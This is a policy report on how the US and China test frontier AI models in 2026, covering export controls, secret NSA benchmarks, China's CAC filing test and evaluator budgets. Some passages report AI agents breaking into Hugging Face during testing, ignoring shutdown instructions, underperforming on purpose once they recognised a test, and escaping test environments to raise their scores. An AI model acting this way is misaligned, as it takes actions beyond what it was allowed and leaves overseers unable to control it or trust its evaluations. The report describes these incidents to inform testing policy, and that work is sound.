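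Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, Commerce's export-control office, defended the decision before a House committee in July. Asked about a reported warning from Amazon's chief executive, he said the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". He pointed to the Commerce center as the office that makes such assessments, S&P Global (2026) reported. He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order, and said it did not need their review.

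#### The legal basis

Lutnick's order was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The Commerce Department has regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) called this letter unprecedented in breadth because it covered all foreign nationals everywhere.

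The letter cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act on interim controls for emerging technology and a rule about military-intelligence users from a short list of countries, including China and Russia. It also relied on the "deemed export" concept, under which giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as sending it to that person's home country.

Somebody who types a question into Fable receives an answer but never sees the model's weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this is probably not a "release" of technology under the rules. The Bureau has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules, and it stated in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not enough to count as a release. The government could reply that foreign companies can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which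 means asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. The essay answers that people can also, with effort, reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, and the rules still don't treat sharing that version as a deemed export.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more favourable to the government and found its authority plausible, though he called the facts murky. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, and the department dropped the controls a week later. No court appears to have settled whether the government had that authority.

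#### How the standoff ended

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique from the Amazon report in over 99 per cent of cases, but Fable now refuses more harmless requests from programmers. By Anthropic's account, the Commerce center tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The public has only the company's version because the center had reportedly received orders to stop publishing its findings. *CAISI Letter* (2026), from Senator Budd's office, raised the reported orders with the White House.

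On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence for either model. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, technical staff to work alongside the evaluators, and computing power for tests.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through a milder version of the same process. In late June, two White House offices asked the company to limit the model to government-approved partners. Axios called this the first such request to an American company before a launch (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). OpenAI complied, sent experts to Washington to help the Commerce center with its tests, and released the model widely on 9 July. A White House official denied clearing it, telling Axios that "no such permission is required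 or granted" (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026).

The path set out in the June order is voluntary, but that doesn't describe the companies' position very well. Kessler told Congress that developers now know his office has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow that path. After what happened to Anthropic, a company would need to be unusually confident in its legal position to refuse a request for a delay.

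The US government can therefore delay a closed American model, at least for some weeks. Its power is weaker than the Fable case suggests, because the order barred only foreigners, and a company able to verify nationality could have kept serving Americans. Export controls would also do little about an open-weight model already downloaded around the world. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the government uses such blunt tools because it lacks a standard process for evaluating models and proportionate remedies for the problems it finds. Anthropic made a similar point while its models were offline. It supports a power to block unsafe releases but wants Congress to create one with clear, transparent rules.

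### Should the tests be secret?

The Trump administration withholds several different things, and the reasons for secrecy are better for some of them than for others.

| Item | Status |
|---|---|
| Benchmark tasks and methods | Classified |
| Threshold for a covered frontier model | Classified; shared with developers "as appropriate" |
| Framework for reviews | Unclassified, but unpublished |
| Names of covered models | Unpublished |

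The security argument for secrecy is strongest for the test tasks, which may contain real vulnerabilities or reveal how the NSA breaks into networks. Secrecy also helps keep the tasks out of models' training data. If the thresholds were public, a foreign government could learn which abilities American officials fear most.

James Sanders of CNAS accepts that evaluators often keep their questions secret, but says they routinely publish their methods and results, including for cyber risks. He adds that a classified threshold gives officials more freedom to choose which models to cover. Suppose the threshold is the ability to complete a certain attack on a company network. If it stays fixed, two models might meet it this year and thirty the next, including some from small companies. If officials keep raising it to cover only the leading models, a model they would have designated last year would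 not be designated this year, although it is just as dangerous. Either policy is defensible, but outsiders who can't see the threshold can't tell which one the NSA follows, or whether it treats rival companies alike.

Equal treatment is a practical concern because the Pentagon was in a legal dispute with Anthropic throughout this period. Smaller developers have a separate complaint, because those the White House did not brief may have to decide whether to join a programme without seeing its rules, as Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out.

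The case for withholding the framework itself is much weaker. It covers matters such as confidentiality, storage and access logs, and the White House has not claimed that it is classified. An official told Axios only that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Representative Lori Trahan wants to move the work to "a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned", according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*.

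The administration could address much of this criticism without revealing any test questions. It could publish the framework and the number of models it has tested, and let experts with security clearances from outside the NSA check whether the agency applies its threshold consistently.

### What a cyber benchmark leaves out

The order's benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that gave excellent help with a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would fall below the threshold. The Commerce center can test for biological and chemical risks under its own mandate, and the NNSA covers nuclear risks, but neither can give a dangerous model a designation like the NSA's. The unpublished framework refers more broadly to "national security risks", so officials may intend to review other dangers too.

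The benchmark also measures a model's capabilities, but the argument over Fable was about whether its safeguards held. The underlying model's exceptional hacking ability was already well known. To judge whether the public version was safe to sell, the government needed to know how hard its filters were to bypass, and the order does not call for a test of that.

The order also does not provide for testing a model's tendency to act without permission. In July, an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's own testing, after the company had loosened the agent's cyber safeguards. Anthropic later confirmed three similar incidents with its models. The voluntary window applies to models that a company plans to give to outsiders, and Sanders notes that it leaves out those used only internally, for instance for the company's own research. He thinks this could encourage companies to keep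 more of their strongest models in-house, where the NSA would not be invited to test them.

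## Who in China has the authority to test models?

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) can keep a chatbot off the Chinese market until it passes a test, which is mostly about political content. No American evaluator has this power. CnAISDA, the organisation that China presents abroad as its AI safety institute, doesn't have it either and does no testing itself.

### CnAISDA

CnAISDA debuted on 11 February 2025 at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. The official list of side events called it "the Chinese equivalent of the AI Safety Institute", according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025). Its website was only in English and had many broken links.

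By then China had lacked an equivalent for more than a year. It had signed the declaration at the British summit in November 2023, but it was not included in the international network of safety institutes, which first met in San Francisco a year later. *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes several groups in Beijing and Shanghai that seemed to be competing to become that equivalent during 2024, some with websites that purported to represent a Chinese institute. Because the new body was a coalition, the government did not have to choose among them.

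The eight founding members are Tsinghua University, Peking University, BAAI, Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development. The last is a body under the industry ministry with little background in AI. Singer and colleagues suggest it may be there to provide administrative support, or to argue for industrial development among members who worry about safety.

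The Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, literally means "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". It puts development before safety, while the English name reverses the order, perhaps to suit each audience. "Network" is also a more accurate description of the body than the English "association". The word for "safety", *anquan*, can equally mean "security", and Chinese officials have often used it for public order and control of information. A promise of "AI safety" in Chinese may therefore cover quite different work from one in English.

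CnAISDA's exact relationship with the government is unclear. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who became its main public advocate, wrote that it was "established with government support". AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that an official of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, has publicly confirmed this. CnAISDA's other prominent figures include Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner who has warned that advanced AI could eliminate humanity, and Xue Lan, an adviser to China's cabinet. Both are at Tsinghua, and CnAISDA uses a Tsinghua address and telephone number.

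CnAISDA's website gave its purpose as "representing China in dialogue and collaboration" with foreign research institutions. In the document it presented in Paris, CnAISDA went further with international proposals. It proposed early-warning thresholds for AI systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks, and called for the international community to be able to curb the spread and operation of dangerous models. It did not offer to measure any Chinese model against such a threshold.

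Singer and colleagues state that CnAISDA "does not itself test and evaluate frontier models". In 2025 they found no sign that it had its own staff, research teams or budget. Three of its members do test models: CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory and BAAI. In some tests they look for answers that would embarrass the Chinese state, and in others for advice on making dangerous chemicals. They did such work before CnAISDA existed and would presumably continue without it.

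CnAISDA came closest to a domestic role in July 2025, when companies repeated a set of voluntary safety commitments under its name. Seventeen developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, had signed the original version with a CAICT-linked industry alliance in December 2024. DeepSeek was not among the signatories in July. CnAISDA has no known way to make companies sign or to check whether they have kept their commitments.

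#### Activity in 2026

On 18 July 2026, CnAISDA held a closed-door meeting on evaluation and standards during the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026) reports more than 70 participants, including conference delegates from Britain, the United States, Singapore and South Korea. Yao named misuse, long-term loss of control and "cognitive erosion" as the main risks of frontier AI, and described Tsinghua's work on automated evaluation. A researcher from Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a framework for grading how mature a developer's safety work is. Participants discussed whether countries could recognise each other's safety standards, and what AI safety institutes should do.

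The members produced all the technical work presented that evening. CnAISDA still describes itself as "a collaborative network", and it plans to advance research on evaluation, promote standards and represent China abroad. AI Frontiers called it more of an engagement platform than a supervision system in 2025, and that remains true after a year and a half.

#### Has the World AI Cooperation Organization replaced it?

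Two days before that meeting, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) lists Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Brazil among the reported founders, but no major Western democracy. WAICO's main purpose is to help developing countries acquire AI skills and infrastructure. At the conference, President Xi Jinping promised 5,000 training places for people from developing countries over five years.

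WAICO overlaps with CnAISDA. Chinese officials want to use WAICO to align governance rules and technical standards between countries, and CnAISDA's members had hoped to shape both. WAICO also has far more political weight than CnAISDA because it is a treaty organisation with Xi's personal backing. If governments begin to negotiate common evaluation standards under Chinese leadership, they will probably do so through WAICO.

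WAICO has not taken over CnAISDA's dealings with other countries' safety institutes. The governments with the most experience testing frontier models, including those of the United States and Britain, have not joined WAICO, so China still needs another way to reach their experts. WAICO also does not appear to have tested any models or received a mandate to do so.

### How the CAC clears a chatbot

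The CAC's authority comes from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. If a service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", a category that in practice includes nearly every general chatbot, the provider must assess the service's security and file with the authorities before launch.

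1. The developer tests its own service and sends the results to the provincial office of the CAC, along with documents on its training data and filters.
2. Officials check the documents and put questions of their own to the service.
3. The national CAC makes the final decision and publishes the names of services that have cleared the process.

The developer of a new chatbot must complete a "filing", which works much like a licence. If the authorities are not satisfied, the developer cannot launch the service to the public, but it can change the model or its filters and try again. A company that builds a product on someone else's cleared model goes through a lighter local registration.

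The Measures also give officials the right to inspect a service after launch, and the provider has to explain its training data and algorithms and supply technical help. The US Commerce Department's center can get the same information only if the developer agrees.

#### Questions and pass marks

A committee called TC260 turns the CAC's rules into detailed requirements. China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) says the committee works with industry experts on cybersecurity standards so that companies know how to follow policies set by higher authorities. For example, TC260 has specified how developers should remove politically sensitive material from their training data.

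In February 2024 TC260 published the requirements for the filing test in a technical document, TC260-003, which lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting subversion, harming the national image or promoting terrorism, and nine are forms of discrimination. The rest cover commercial wrongdoing, other people's rights, and reliability in sensitive fields such as medicine. A national standard that follows the same approach took effect in November 2025.

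The developer writes its own bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks, plus 500 questions the model should refuse and 500 it should answer. It then draws random samples from each.

| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on the 31 risks | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

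The last test prevents developers from passing with a chatbot that avoids every sensitive subject. It must include questions on China's political system, history and culture, which the model has to answer acceptably.

#### Which catastrophic capabilities does the test cover?

The filing test covers almost no risks of mass harm. Singer and colleagues say the assessments required by the 2023 rules focus mainly on politically sensitive content. Of the 31 risks, the promotion of terrorism comes closest to mass harm, but a model that refuses to praise a terrorist group might still explain how to culture a pathogen. The 2024 document told developers to pay attention to models that might deceive people or copy themselves, and to misuse for malware or for biological and chemical weapons, but it set no questions or pass marks for any of these.

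The scoring would also work poorly for catastrophic risks. Suppose TC260 added biological weapons as a 32nd risk and required 50 questions on it, the most it requires for any existing risk. In a bank of 2,000 questions, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 of them. A model that gave a dangerous answer to all 25 would lose only 2.5 percentage points and could still pass. An average works reasonably well for many small harms, such as rude or biased answers, but for weapons an evaluator would need a separate pass mark and would have to assess how bad the worst answer was.

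The filing test also measures safeguards rather than capability, because it checks the finished service with its filters in place. Many leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, and anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the filters that helped the service pass.

Another gap in the process is that the Measures exempt companies and research institutions that develop AI without offering it to the public in China. A laboratory could therefore train a model with strong cyber capabilities and use it internally without filing anything. The American order of June 2026 has a similar gap.

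### The AI Safety Governance Frameworks

TC260 deals with catastrophic risks in a separate series of documents, the AI Safety Governance Frameworks. It published the first in September 2024 and has updated it every September since. The CAC has not rushed to add binding rules since its generative AI measures and relies on these updates to stay influential, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*.

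#### Framework 2.0

TC260 released Framework 2.0 on 15 September 2025. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) describes it as a move from a static list of risks to governance over a system's whole life cycle. According to the preface, AI had advanced "beyond expectation" since the first version, notably through strong reasoning models.

The drafters pointed out that training data contain basic theory relevant to nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. They worried that extremists could use models to find and combine this knowledge, gain the ability to build weapons and defeat existing controls. On loss of control, they did not rule out a sudden leap in AI's intelligence, after which systems might acquire resources, copy themselves and compete with humans for power. Both concerns are similar to those in British and American papers on frontier risk.

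Their remedies were much less specific. For the danger that criminals would use open models to train malicious ones, for instance, the proposed remedy was stronger assessment of how security flaws spread from those models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found this "unsatisfying" but considered the acknowledgement of the danger a significant development. A developer following this advice would still not know which test to run or which results should cause concern.

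#### Framework 3.0

In September 2026 TC260 replaced Framework 2.0 with *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which reflects a year in which AI agents caused real incidents. It describes models that ignored shutdown instructions, deliberately did worse after recognising a test, or escaped their test environments and broke into real systems to improve their scores. The last of these closely resembles the incident involving OpenAI's agent and Hugging Face. TC260 concludes that such behaviour threatens the validity of safety evaluations. This is a concern about propensity, which the filing test does not measure.

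The new version also has a section on AI's effects on cybersecurity. It predicts that people with little skill will launch complex attacks by giving instructions in ordinary language, and that defences based on fixed rules will fail. It also says that an agent pursuing a legitimate goal might decide on its own to attack a system. The preface calls for vigilance about AI that improves itself faster than people can foresee or control.

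Some of the content is more political. The drafters list foreign export controls as a supply-chain risk, alongside technical dangers such as faulty chips. They also make promoting innovation the "first priority" of AI governance, which reflects the Chinese government's reluctance to let safety work slow its industry much.

#### Guidance and duty

None of the frameworks requires companies to test anything. In 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a reprint of an interview with the state broadcaster CCTV, the legal scholar Wen Yuheng calls Framework 3.0 guidance rather than mandatory law, but also a yardstick that regulators can use when supervising companies. He expects companies that follow it to earn more trust from users.

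A legal duty to test would have to specify who tests which models, by what date, and what happens to a company that refuses or fails. The filing rules do this for political content. Without such details, a company can agree with the warning about biological weapons and still release its next model without any biology tests, and no official would have clear grounds to object.

In China, though, guidance can become binding in practice. TC260's document on the filing test was not a law either, but it became compulsory because the CAC would not clear a service that did not meet it. The CAC could do the same with parts of Framework 3.0, probably without new legislation. American officials cannot do this because they have no clearance process to which they could add a new test.

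### Do any rules of 2026 require frontier testing?

As of early December 2026, no Chinese rule in force appears to require a developer to test a model for catastrophic capabilities. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in effect since 1 January, calls for better monitoring and assessment of AI risks but doesn't prescribe any tests. CAICT has invited companies to sign up for its 2026 safety assessments, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, but participation is voluntary.

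This may change. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from a Beijing-based safety organisation, reported in September that the regulator had flagged loss of control and the combination of AI and biology as risks. In October the newsletter covered draft AI laws written by experts, which have no legal force but can influence official drafts. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*, the government may also introduce "tiered governance" of open-weight models, with stricter treatment for riskier ones. Sorting models into tiers by capability would require somebody to test them.

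### Export controls on advanced models

The strongest new legal measure of 2026 was on exports and came from the Commerce Ministry (MOFCOM). From June, officials held closed-door talks about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* names Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu among the companies involved, and describes options ranging from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China. Leaders of Chinese laboratories told Graylin in July that they felt no government pressure to stop publishing weights.

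On 16 October, MOFCOM and the science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to China's list of banned and restricted exports, 23 of them in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power (*商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026). The public had until 15 November to comment, and the final list does not appear to be out yet.

Two of the AI entries directly concern a catastrophic capability. The ministries would ban the export of technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI, and restrict the export of technology that uses AI to help find software vulnerabilities. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xie and Huang, 2026) quotes a ministry spokesperson who justified the ban by the danger of attacks on critical infrastructure, defence and government systems, and who also mentioned non-state actors and the need to keep AI under human control.

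Exporting models with more than 2 trillion parameters would also require permission, according to Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), though the exceptions are generous.

| How a restricted model reaches foreigners | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Online access, apps or small versions on users' devices | No control |
| Weights or research already public | No control |
| New open-source release | Automatic licence |
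| Installation on the company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Other installation on servers abroad | Export licence |

These exceptions make the draft almost the reverse of the American action against Fable. China's ministry would control transfers of the model itself but not restrict online access, and it would approve new open-source releases more or less on request. The draft seems designed mainly to let officials learn who is taking which technology abroad, with the option of tightening the rules later. Rules meant mainly to prevent misuse would restrict open releases first.

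One part took effect on 16 October and requires companies to register before they sell or license any of the listed technologies to foreigners. They must state the recipient, destination, purpose and price. The ministry's summary of the required information does not mention test results. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration by 22 October. Six days is hardly enough time for officials to have evaluated a frontier model, though they may have had earlier tests to rely on.

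A ministry spokesperson said most entries on the draft list have specific technical thresholds, according to ifeng's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). An official can easily check a threshold such as 2 trillion parameters without running the model, but parameter count is a poor guide to danger. Developers keep getting more capability out of smaller models, so a model with 1 trillion parameters may well be better at hacking than last year's model of twice the size. The entries on malicious code and vulnerabilities relate more directly to danger. To apply them to a general-purpose model, someone would need to establish how well it writes malware or finds flaws, and the ministry did not say who would do this when it explained the draft.

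### Is a Chinese institute missing?

Paul Triolo, writing with Graylin and colleagues after the Shanghai conference, thinks China has built a distributed system, as it did for semiconductors, quantum technology and biotechnology. Foreign observers spent about two years asking where China's AI safety institute was, which he thinks may have been the wrong question. Shanghai AI Laboratory develops testing tools, while institutes in Beijing identify which risks to test for. CAICT and TC260 write standards, and CnAISDA handles relations with foreign counterparts.

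Triolo's description fits the activity well. Chinese institutions do test for catastrophic capabilities, and counting only a single national institute would miss nearly all of this work. A network also has advantages. The White House disrupted the American center by removing one director, but no single dismissal could do similar damage to the Chinese evaluators. Separate institutions can also catch each other's mistakes.

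The United States also divides model testing among several bodies, and this is not taken to mean that it lacks national capacity. Dispersal alone therefore does not show that China lacks it.

The argument that China lacks a testing institute is stronger when it concerns the authority to test. American officials have publicly assigned the Commerce center and the NSA particular risks to test for. No public Chinese document appears to give any institution a comparable instruction to test the country's strongest models. In July 2024 the Communist Party's leadership called for an "AI safety supervision system", which many observers took as a sign that it would create a testing institute. CnAISDA was launched seven months later, but without a mandate to test models.

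Triolo acknowledges much of this. He sees little public evidence that Shanghai AI Laboratory can demand unreleased models from companies such as Alibaba or DeepSeek, or that its findings automatically affect regulatory approval. The laboratory also trains its own models, so rivals would have good reason to hesitate before sharing unreleased ones. In a distributed system, somebody needs to settle such conflicts and make sure some institution covers each important risk, but it is hard to say who does that in China.

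The regulators' priorities are another obstacle. People close to them told Graylin that, in practice, "safety" means security and control of information. He found comparatively little attention to chemical, biological and nuclear misuse, and said Chinese frontier laboratories treat safety mainly as a matter of compliance. If so, a developer that passes the CAC's test has little official reason to take the harder ones. Triolo left the same conference more hopeful, and considered Xi's remarks on AI safety groundbreaking. Both may be right, since a leader's speech can take years to change what officials ask for in a filing.

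Secret testing could change this assessment. China's security services and military have reason to study what frontier models can do in cyberattacks, and they probably wouldn't announce it. China has no public counterpart to the American order of June 2026, which is fairly good evidence that no civilian body has a public mandate, but weak evidence about what the security services do.

Judging by public evidence, research on frontier risks in China is spread across several institutions, and no national evaluator has the authority to require tests for those risks. The institutions that test for catastrophic capabilities have no known power over developers. The CAC does have such power, but its tests do not cover those capabilities. China could make frontier tests mandatory through its existing institutions faster than the United States could create a licensing system from nothing. TC260 could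 write a frontier test into its standards, Shanghai AI Laboratory or CAICT could run it, and the CAC could refuse to clear services that had not passed it. The CAC would still have to decide what to do about open weights, which a developer can publish without launching a chatbot.

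## How do staff, money and computing compare?

Congress has given the Commerce Department's center about $10 million a year since 2024, a very small sum for an office that tests the world's most advanced models. It is unclear how much China's main evaluators, Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, spend on similar work, or how many people they assign to it.

### Ten million dollars or fifteen?

Published budgets for the center differ mainly because some include a loan. FedScoop reported that Congress provided $10 million for fiscal 2026 (October 2025 to September 2026), the same as in each of the two previous years. Federal Budget IQ quotes the accompanying instructions, which set aside at least $55 million for NIST's AI research and "up to" $10 million for the center, so NIST could have spent less than $10 million on it.

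The center also had a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances better IT in federal agencies. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, spreads the loan over fiscal 2025 and 2026. Adding half of it to the appropriation gives about $15 million for 2026. The loan predates the center's present duties but was for closely related work on methods and tools for testing models. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists a 2025 transfer of $4.3 million for "IT modernization" from the General Services Administration, which runs the fund. This may be the first part of the loan, though NIST does not identify it as such.

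The same difference explains why two comparisons with Britain seem to conflict. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the center's $10 million is about an eighth of the British institute's budget, while Transformer reports that the British institute has almost six times the center's $15 million. Both imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million. IFP calculated that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain as a share of total government spending. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because testing a model costs about the same in a large country as in a small one.

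The loan period ended on 30 September, the last day of fiscal 2026. Unless the center saved some of the money or found other funding to replace it, it now has about a third less to spend than it had in the summer.

### The 2027 budget

Fiscal 2027 began on 1 October, and Congress has not yet agreed a full budget. The White House asked for $27 million for the center, an $11 million base plus a $16 million increase. About $11 million of the increase would pay for rapid testing of American and foreign models, and $5 million for research and published evaluations. The $16 million was the only programme increase in a request that would cut NIST's total budget by more than half, from $1.85 billion to $854 million. NIST planned to publish eight reports on frontier models in 2027 with the extra money and four without it. The administration has since stopped the center from publishing its assessments.

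The House Appropriations Committee (2026) recommended less, up to $15 million, with part of it for grants to make AI chips secure and verify their location. With the loan gone, this would leave the center with no more money for testing than it had in 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its bill for the Commerce Department on 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year.

In the meantime the government is running on a stopgap law, which the House approved on 1 September and which expires on 11 December (Smith 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*). Trapnell (2026) reported in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* that Congress would most likely pass another stopgap lasting until February or March. Stopgaps generally hold agencies at existing funding levels, so the center will probably continue at roughly $10 million a year through the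 winter, and it cannot count on the increase.

Some lawmakers want to give the center far more. Obernolte's bill to write the center into law authorises $20 million a year, although the appropriations committees would still have to provide the money. Obernolte offered and then withdrew a committee amendment that would have raised the figure to $100 million, according to FedScoop. But two people familiar with the discussions told Transformer that a procedural rule had stopped amendments for more money before they were formally introduced, because the appropriators had set a ceiling of $20 million. Perhaps Obernolte raised the larger figure to make his case, knowing that the committee could not adopt it. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the amendment. OpenAI, whose models the center tests, has also asked policymakers to give the center more money.

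### What would $84 million buy?

IFP estimated that the center needs at least $84 million a year to do everything the administration has asked of it. IFP listed the tasks in the AI Action Plan and Lutnick's 2025 announcement, then worked out the staff each would need.

| Item | Annual cost |
|---|---|
| Bringing frontier AI experts into government | $3.5 million |
| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6 million |
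| Monitoring AI progress and running evaluations | $13.7 million |
| Sharing findings, shaping international standards, working with industry | $10.2 million |
| Support staff and overhead | about $19.2 million |
| Contracts and grants | about $7.1 million |
| Computing | about $5.7 million |
| **Total** | **$84 million** |

IFP published the first four figures and the total. The other three follow from its assumptions that contracts cost 10 per cent, and computing 8 per cent, of the combined bill for staff and overhead. The $84 million total is therefore 1.18 times that bill, which comes to about $71.2 million. Subtracting the $52 million for the four tasks leaves $19.2 million for support staff and overhead.

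The largest item pays for engineers to build tests for weapons-related knowledge, backdoors and resistance to attack. IFP expects the center to need most of these engineers early on, because a finished test "can run for many years before needing major updates". This looks optimistic, since AISI's Zero Energy range, which took five months to build, is already too easy for GPT-6.2 Astra. If tests become too easy that quickly, the engineers will have to keep building new ones instead of moving to other work.

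Running evaluations is cheaper but still needs a lot of skilled labour. Besides elicitation, staff have to read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to see whether it really solved a problem or the question was faulty. The same item covers work with the intelligence agencies on how foreign organisations use AI.

The estimate is reasonable as a rough guide, but its closeness to Britain's budget only weakly confirms it, because IFP used the British institute's staffing to check its figures. The estimate also covers tasks with little connection to catastrophic capabilities, such as tests for Communist Party propaganda and work to make American AI standards dominant abroad. A government that wanted only to test for catastrophic capabilities could spend less.

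IFP's minimal version of the center would cost $26 million. It could run basic tests for cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear risks and write baseline standards, but it would have little time to work with industry or foreign partners. The White House requested about the same amount, $27 million. The administration prepared that request before Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed how good models had become at cyberattacks.

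The administration could also fund the center without waiting for Congress. IFP estimates that NIST's leaders have discretion over roughly 70 per cent of the agency's $1.1 billion main research account. Raising the center's budget from $15 million to $84 million would take about 6 per cent of that account, though the "up to" wording from Congress might be an obstacle. Commerce also has a fund for one-off expenses, and other agencies could pay the center for evaluations or lend it staff.

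### People and pay

The center's exact headcount is unclear. NIST's budget lists 93 positions in 2026 for its whole AI programme, which includes work outside the center. Transformer reported only that the British institute has more than three times the center's staff.

IFP assumes that each employee costs $350,000 a year, including benefits and other employment costs, or about $454,000 with its allowances for overhead, contracts and computing. As a rough estimate, at the higher rate $15 million would support about 33 people, $10 million about 22, and $84 million about 185. The center may have more people than estimated, because many government salaries are lower than IFP assumes and other agencies can lend it experts.

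ABC News mentioned departures from the center but did not say how many. They include Elizabeth Kelly in February 2025 and, more recently, Chris Fall, who resigned after a few months, leaving the head of NIST as acting director. NIST's AI programme grew from 81 positions in 2025 to 93 in 2026, while the agency's main research account shrank from 2,675 to 2,450. The center may not have received any of the new AI positions.

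The 2027 request would add 34 posts, including five AI evaluation scientists and two senior specialists in offensive cyber operations. Two of the posts are for "physical scientists", but no job title mentions biology or chemistry, so the center would presumably keep borrowing most of its weapons expertise from other agencies.

NIST budgeted salaries of about $144,000 or $169,000 for the technical posts. IFP thinks that a typical technical employee should earn about $195,000, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington, and that senior researchers will need more. NIST has special authority to pay some scientists above that limit. Frontier developers can still easily outbid NIST, and a larger appropriation would not change this if it funded more posts at the same salaries.

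### How large are the Chinese teams?

Shanghai AI Laboratory is much larger than the American center and does a wider range of work, so its total staff and budget are poor measures of its capacity to test for catastrophic capabilities. It trains the InternLM language models and the InternVL models, which also handle images, and applies AI to scientific research. It also runs OpenCompass, a platform with hundreds of tests, most of which measure ordinary abilities. CAICT's work is even broader and includes telecommunications research, industrial policy and standards for many technologies other than AI.

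NIST's 2026 total of $1.85 billion and 2,729 positions would similarly overstate the size of its AI testing effort. The budget is about 185 times the center's appropriation, and most of NIST's staff work on other subjects, such as fire safety, manufacturing and the accuracy of measuring instruments.

A fair comparison would count only the people who design, run and interpret tests for catastrophic capabilities in each country. It is unclear how many such people the two Chinese institutions have, or how much money funds their work. If a laboratory employs 1,000 people and 3 per cent of them work on frontier safety, that team has 30 people, about the same as the estimate for the American center. At 15 per cent, it has 150, five times as many. Published papers give some indication of team size, but many authors are students or spend most of their time on other projects.

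Counting only dedicated safety staff, however, would understate China's capacity. Triolo, Graylin and colleagues point out that people who train large models learn how to evaluate them, including how instructions, settings and contaminated tests affect a score. A small safety team in Shanghai can ask model engineers in the same organization for help, and can probably use their chips. The American center has no model builders of its own, although it has hired former employees of the frontier developers.

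The center's $10 million is only part of what the United States spends, just as the Shanghai laboratory is only part of the Chinese effort. American nuclear laboratories contribute experts, and the NSA tests models with staff and computing whose cost is secret. China's security services may do the same.

### Do chip restrictions reduce safety testing?

The 2027 request for the American center has no separate line for the computing that evaluations need. It adds $1.8 million for equipment and $2.1 million for services from outside government, and either amount could cover some computing. Developers may also help, as Anthropic has promised to do.

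Single test runs can be cheap. One attempt on Zero Energy cost $50, and even at ten times that price, $1 million would pay for 2,000 attempts. Retraining large models costs much more, but skilled staff are probably scarcer at the center than chips.

Chinese developers have a harder time getting chips because the United States restricts exports of the best ones to China. Practitioners at the Shanghai conference in July said Huawei's chips were roughly two generations behind the international leaders. Several people there told Graylin that the restrictions harm safety, because a laboratory short of computing power has less to spare for tests and is more likely to cut corners. They argued that if Washington cared about safety, it would let China have more chips.

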